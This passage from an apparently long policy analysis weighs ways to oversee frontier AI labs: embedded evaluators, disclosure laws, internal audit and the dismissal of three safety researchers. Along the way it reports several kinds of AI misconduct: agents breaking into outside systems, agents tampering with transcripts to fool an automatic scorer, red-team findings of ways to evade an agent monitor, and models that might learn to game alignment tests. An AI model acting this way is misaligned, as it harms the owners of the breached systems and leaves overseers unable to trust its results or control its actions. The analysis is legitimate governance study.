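METR's questions are mostly about the models. The answers would show which safeguards a lab had switched off, but not necessarily whether someone had switched them off to meet a deadline. Investigators could find that out by asking for the release schedule and the messages of whoever approved the test, which would take much less work than retraining a model. The boards that investigated the shuttle accidents examined managers' decisions as closely as the hardware.

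Those boards could also insist on answers, whereas a lab can turn METR away. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but it may lack the expertise to interpret what it receives. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. An investigation that combined METR's skills with a committee's legal powers could answer more questions than METR or the committee could alone.

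### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator can see a problem before it becomes an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument holds in this case, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model. Apollo was arguing for work it hoped to do itself, and seven weeks later OpenAI announced Apollo as one of its four assessors.

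Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced its pilot on November 16.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
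|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether they matter | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
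| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's team has similar access, but bank examiners work for an agency that can give a bank orders. METR's staff can only object, and later tell the public that they objected. Their main source of influence is therefore the freedom to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treats Anthropic's lack of a veto as the most important part of the deal. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

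On September 12, Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilot fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much looser than Altman's, so the pilot can satisfy the accord without keeping his promise.

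The pilot's assignments are still substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training, evaluations and staff use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

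A six-week stay may be long enough to judge a set of tests, but it is poorly suited to observing rare decisions. If it began on a random day of the year, it would have about a one in seven chance of overlapping the eleven days from June 27 to July 7. Even then, the assessors would learn of a restart only if their scope included it or somebody told them.

OpenAI's power to ask for a delay in publication is sensible for some findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's principles is to allow time for repairs before publication. If an assessor finds a way past a monitor, publishing the method immediately could help an attacker or teach it to a model. A finding that managers cut a test short doesn't need a delay, because nobody can exploit it.

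Outsiders have found faults that labs had missed. In a test that METR described on October 22, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new ways for an agent to avoid it. In March, a METR employee had also found new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's agents still broke into other companies' systems between April and July, during tests that a contractor helped to run. An outside check improves the part of a lab that the evaluators examine, but may not improve the rest.

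### What METR had to leave out

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither. Two weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment.

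This doesn't mean Anthropic had become more secretive. The October review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on extensive private data. Evaluators with more access learn more of what a company wants to keep from its competitors.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report, and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers can't check whether METR or Anthropic was right, so the evaluators' reputation matters almost as much as their evidence.

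### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act already apply to frontier developers, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply to them from January 1, 2027. The AI Act has rules for developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties if a model poses a systemic risk. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

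| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Not yet in force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Signatories must give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
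| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No protections of its own | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 legally requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's single week of tests for GPT-4o would be a violation only if its framework had required more time. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for the largest companies. OpenAI took in that much about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

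California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either side of whether the fourth applies, because agents did tamper with their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, the tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people.

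The EU's rules have a different gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research and has not put on the market. The model behind most of the attack fit that description. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so the duty to report might depend on the small share of agents that ran on it. Under the code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

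OpenAI would have met any of these deadlines, because it disclosed the breach within about a day of linking it to OpenAI's own agents. Earlier reports could have helped more, but none of the three laws clearly requires a lab to report a near miss, such as the message board that staff saw in May and again in June. If OpenAI had needed to describe the June alert to a regulator within 72 hours, then before the tests restarted on July 7 someone would have had to write down what the agents were doing.

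The laws cover some of what happens inside the labs. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. Under the EU code, signatories promise to give their evaluation teams adequate resources and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, while the outside evaluators have no comparable authority.

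On September 4, three state legislators asked AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53; Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law; and Daniel Didech of Illinois. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them calling the breach "a warning shot to us all". The appeal suggests that Wiener and Bores did not think their own laws sufficient. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of a federal AI safety law before the November elections as already remote.

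The main federal check before a release is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. It signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that a lab lacks. But a company can leave its agreement, and the center cannot block a release. A review tied to release would also not have covered a research model that OpenAI planned to keep internal.

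### Late news for Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

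This is a harder test of disclosure than the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI could not have kept secret because Hugging Face had already announced it. The Australian government depended much more on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

The American and European laws would have done little to make the news arrive sooner. Labs send reports under California's SB 53 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reports under the EU code to European authorities. A breach with minor effects would also fall below most of SB 53's thresholds. A lab could obey all of these laws without telling a foreign government that an AI agent had entered its systems.

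Under a better rule, a lab that finds its agent has entered a system without permission would have to tell the system's owner within 72 hours, however small the damage. The owner can best judge what the agent saw and which passwords to change. But prompt disclosure also depends on monitoring, because a deadline that runs from discovery puts no pressure on a lab to discover break-ins. Anthropic took at least six months to notice its January break-in, and would have met the deadline by reporting it three days after that.

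### An auditor who answers to the board

A lab could do some of these checks itself if the people doing them did not report to the executives they were checking. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors examine whether a company's risk management practices are effective. They are independent of senior management and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

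Schuett draws on a corporate governance model with three lines of responsibility. The staff who build and run the product manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs mostly with the specialists, since it advises the company's leaders.

An auditor would have had a good chance of finding the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Listing every test that used a strong model with reduced safeguards, and asking which monitors were running on each, would have been enough. Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. The two employees who warned about monitoring emailed executives, but an auditor could have taken the same warning to directors who were not responsible for the release date.

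Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if auditors can recognise a bad practice. Managers can influence the audit team's budget, access and careers even if the team formally reports to the board. Audits are also periodic, so an auditor would probably not have reviewed the July 7 restart in time.

### Three dismissals

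Outside checks depend on lab staff who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

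The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

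Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while raising a real safety concern, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly because it dislikes the concern. The dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent, because we don't know exactly what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed at the time, or how OpenAI had treated people who shared similar information for other reasons. They are good evidence that OpenAI's staff and managers disagreed about what employees may tell an outside evaluator.

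California's whistleblower protections might not settle the matter, because SB 53 doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the researchers had also raised the same concerns with one of these recipients, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

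The effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. An employee who is unsure whether a conversation with METR is allowed will probably avoid it, and the evaluators will not know what they missed. The protocols that OpenAI published for its pilot in November include a section on assessors' discussions with employees. Staff need a clear rule on what they may discuss and a way to get a quick answer when they are unsure.

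### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

A shortage of skilled people limits outside evaluation more than a shortage of money does. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little next to what a frontier lab spends. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of several labs at once. Hosting six resident evaluators would burden a small developer much more than it would Anthropic. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its strictest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

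Labs have good reason to worry about secrecy, because every person with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk of theft by working on the lab's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, but the lab still controls what the evaluators can see.

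That control can lead to capture, in which a watchdog gradually comes to serve the organisation it watches. METR refuses payment for these assessments, and Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Even with both rules, evaluators still need the lab to keep giving them access. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, unless the law requires it to have an evaluator and someone else chooses which one.

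Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. An auditor could confirm that a lab had run every test on its list and still know little about the danger. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

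The objection applies most strongly to broad claims, such as the claim that a model is aligned. Many of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were simpler, and checking for them doesn't require a mature science of alignment. A checklist could cover whether a monitor is running, whether a sandbox has an open connection to the internet, and whether the person approving a restart has read the last incident report. It would be useful as long as nobody mistook it for proof that the model was safe.

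The hasty restart is the hardest failure for an outsider to prevent, because it happened within days. An evaluator would have needed to be in the building, know about the message board, and have the authority to delay the tests. The table shows what each measure could have done about four kinds of failure.

| Measure | Shortened test | Overruled warning | Untested safeguard | Hasty restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
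| Independent investigation | Could explain it afterwards, with access to schedules | Could explain it afterwards, with access to staff and messages | Could identify it afterwards | Could explain it afterwards |
| Embedded evaluators | Could report it | Could report it if staff felt free to talk | Could test it, if in scope | Could object but not stop it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Could punish it if the framework promised a longer test | California protects some staff who report it | Could punish it if the framework promised a test | Little effect |
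| EU rules and code | Require adequate resources for testing | Protect staff who report breaches of the Act | Require testing for models on the market | Little effect on an unreleased model |
| Voluntary US testing before release | Could add a second test | No effect | Could find some faults before a launch | No effect |
| Internal audit | Could report it to the board | Could take it to the board | Likely to find it | Too slow, unless restarts needed its approval |
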